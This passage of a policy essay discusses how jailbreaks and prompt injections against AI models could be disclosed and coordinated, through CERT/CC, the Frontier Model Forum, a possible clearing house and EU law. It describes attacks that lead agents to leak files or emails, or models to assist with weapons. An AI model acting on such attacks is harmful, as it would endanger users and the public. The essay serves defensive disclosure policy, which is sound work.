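The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were all in the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, are not members, and neither is SpaceXAI. In the four-model example, the developer of the public model could easily be the one that is not told about the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Outside finders do not take part directly in the exchange, so their reports reach it only if a member passes them on.

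CERT/CC already deals with finders, vendors and the public. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that CERT/CC staff could check a report from FLARE-AI against several vendors' products, assign CVE identifiers and publish a Vulnerability Note. That would work well for a prompt injection that makes agents leak files, but less well for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons, because judging the answers takes specialists in biology or chemistry and CERT/CC pressures vendors mainly by warning the public.

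Government institutes are more likely to have such specialists. The contest organisers also set a useful precedent for what to share with these institutes. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, and gave everything to Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They published only 95 attacks, all of them against Qwen and none of which had worked on a closed model. Qwen's users had more reason than anyone else to object to that choice, since the published attacks targeted their model.

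For most flaws in AI products, an expanded CERT/CC seems the best choice, because it has a working procedure and a fixed deadline. Jailbreaks that elicit help with biological and similar weapons need a smaller body with its own specialists and secure systems. That body could be the clearing house, provided that institutes in more than one country can see its cases. Developers outside the United States may otherwise hesitate to send their worst weaknesses to a body that answers only to the US government.

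### Objections to a central body

A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, including foreign intelligence services. The risk depends heavily on how long the coordinator keeps them. A coordinator that receives 20 a month would hold about 40 at any time if it deleted each after two months, but 1,200 after five years if it kept them all. Many of the old ones would no longer work on hosted models, but they might still work on downloaded copies.

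A coordinator can delete an attack and still prove later what it received by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes such a fingerprint for each software bug its models find, and reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. A clearing house could keep the fingerprints and leave the prompts with the affected developers. It would have to ask for a prompt again to test a later model, which seems acceptable. The shared data for training filters is harder to protect this way, because it must contain realistic attacks to be useful.

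Sharing among rivals may also raise questions under competition law, which generally bars competitors from coordinating commercial decisions. The Frontier Model Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of its agreement and on legal protections. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving filters or testing models. The problem looks manageable, because a description of a jailbreak reveals little about prices or product plans.

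If several developers fund a bounty together and agree on what to pay for a jailbreak, the main buyers have fixed a price, and finders may earn less than they would from competing programmes. The clearing house could avoid this by setting the rewards itself and letting each developer offer more.

The objection that a voluntary body can't make anyone repair anything is harder to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even Gleave's testing organisation, which has good contacts with developers, gets no guarantee that they will act on a finding. The Forum's agreement may contain sanctions, but its full text isn't public, according to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of the agreement.

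CERT/CC can't order repairs either. Its threat to publish on day 45 is weak for a weapons jailbreak, because a responsible coordinator would never publish the method while it still works. CERT/CC could still announce that a named developer had known of a critical jailbreak for 90 days and had not blocked it. Customers and regulators could use that information, and attackers would learn little beyond which model to try.

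Companies accept disclosure deadlines more readily for other people's products than for their own. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, usually allows 90 days for bugs that the company's models find in open-source software. The policy generally doesn't cover reports to Anthropic itself, and the company's security bounty sets no date after which a finder may publish. A common coordinator could hold every developer to the same limit.

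### The load from bugs found by AI

Any new task for CERT/CC or the CVE Program would come at a bad time, because AI tools now find ordinary software bugs faster than people can handle them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress was now limited by checking, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

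By 2 November, the search of open-source software had produced the following totals, according to Anthropic:

- 37,966 possible vulnerabilities found by its models;
- 6,376 reviewed by outside security firms, which confirmed 6,009;
- 5,087 reported to the maintainers of 680 projects;
- 629 patched, as far as Anthropic knew.

About 12% of the reported vulnerabilities therefore had a patch. That figure understates how quickly maintainers work, since some reports were only days old. The 3,225 reports sent without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, may also include false alarms. But there is still a backlog, as Anthropic says human review limits the pace and holds back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity.

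The public CVE catalogue shows the same surge. Epoch AI (2026) counted entries from 21 well-known organisations and found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities as any month before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model in April. Greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the increase.

Better reports have not necessarily made the work easier. A DEF CON speaker quoted in Cybersecurity Dive (2026) said that inaccurate AI-generated reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year. Later models produced mostly valid reports, but their mistakes became so convincing that a maintainer might find it quicker to change the code than to check the claim.

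Some people at the CVE Program's July forum were less alarmed. Jerry Gamblin argued that the catalogue is growing mostly because detection has improved and more organisations are reporting, and that only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. Chris Nims of Capital One, a bank that uses AI to write repairs, said that about 80% of those repairs needed no human changes. Gamblin's point may reassure companies deciding what to patch, but it helps a coordinator less, because somebody has to read a report before knowing that it isn't urgent.

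Reports of AI flaws could arrive in similar numbers. The contest described by Dziemian and colleagues produced 8,648 successful attacks. If each came in as a separate report and took two hours to reproduce, one person would need about ten years to get through them. Grouping similar attacks would cut this time sharply, as would requiring finders to report each method once, with a count of its successes. A coordinator for AI flaws would still need its own staff, because criminals could be using a jailbreak before anyone opens a report queued behind thousands of ordinary bugs.

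In July, the White House (2026) responded to the surge in software bugs by launching a clearing house called Gold Eagle under an executive order of 2 June. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, run it with companies that take part voluntarily. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), its tasks under the order are to prevent duplicate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings, and prioritize repairs and the distribution of patches.

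Gold Eagle uses AI to protect software. Its announced tasks do not include handling jailbreaks or other flaws in AI models, although it could presumably handle a conventional bug in the code around a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says it will probably rely on VINCE, CERT/CC's platform, and reports that some security specialists doubt it will do much about the shortage of people to fix vulnerabilities. If it does use VINCE, reports of AI flaws from FLARE-AI will pass through the same system, and CERT/CC will have to make sure they don't get lost.

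### What the law requires

Vendors used to decide largely for themselves how to handle disclosure. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as a change from mainly voluntary sharing to legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

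The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report on an exploited vulnerability within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The reports go through a single platform to ENISA and a national response team. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

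The duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act and products that the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). It applies only once a manufacturer knows of an exploited weakness, and manufacturers needn't search their old products for them. This partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. A member that learns from a rival that criminals are exploiting the same weakness in its own product may have 24 hours to report it. The Forum's members have an interest in fewer duties, but lawmakers could address the concern by preventing information that a company receives this way from being used against it in court.

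The European platform stores dangerous information in one place. National teams normally pass reports on to their counterparts in other affected countries, but the European Commission has adopted rules on when a team may withhold a report. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* describes this as an exception for cases where the details could spread before a fix exists.

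Whether the duties apply to an AI model depends on how people get the model. The Act applies to "products with digital elements", a broad category of connected hardware and software, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes. This clearly includes a toy or robot with a built-in language model, and a chatbot app for a phone. If the app's maker also developed the model that runs on its servers, the model probably counts as part of the product, because the Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work. The Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that exists only as a website, or weights that a developer releases for free and earns no money from. It is also doubtful whether weights alone count as software under the Act.

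Even for a covered product, a jailbreak may not meet the Act's test for reporting. The test requires a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A prompt injection that criminals use to read customers' emails through an app easily meets this test. A jailbreak that makes the app write fraudulent letters is much less certain to meet it, for the same reasons that it may not deserve a CVE identifier. The consultant's jailbreak requires no report unless attackers use it.

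The EU's AI Act covers some of the remaining cases. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, however people access the model. This duty applies only once serious harm has occurred, so it doesn't cover a dangerous jailbreak that a finder reports before then. Neither law requires developers to warn their competitors.

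The Cyber Resilience Act will go a little further from December 2027, when a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the bank builds a downloaded model into its app, and the law treats the model as a component and the jailbreak as a vulnerability, the bank will have to tell the model's developer. That would close a gap in ISECOM's rules, under which the report can stop at the bank. It is less clear that the duty would apply if the bank only reaches the model over the internet, as its chatbot does now.
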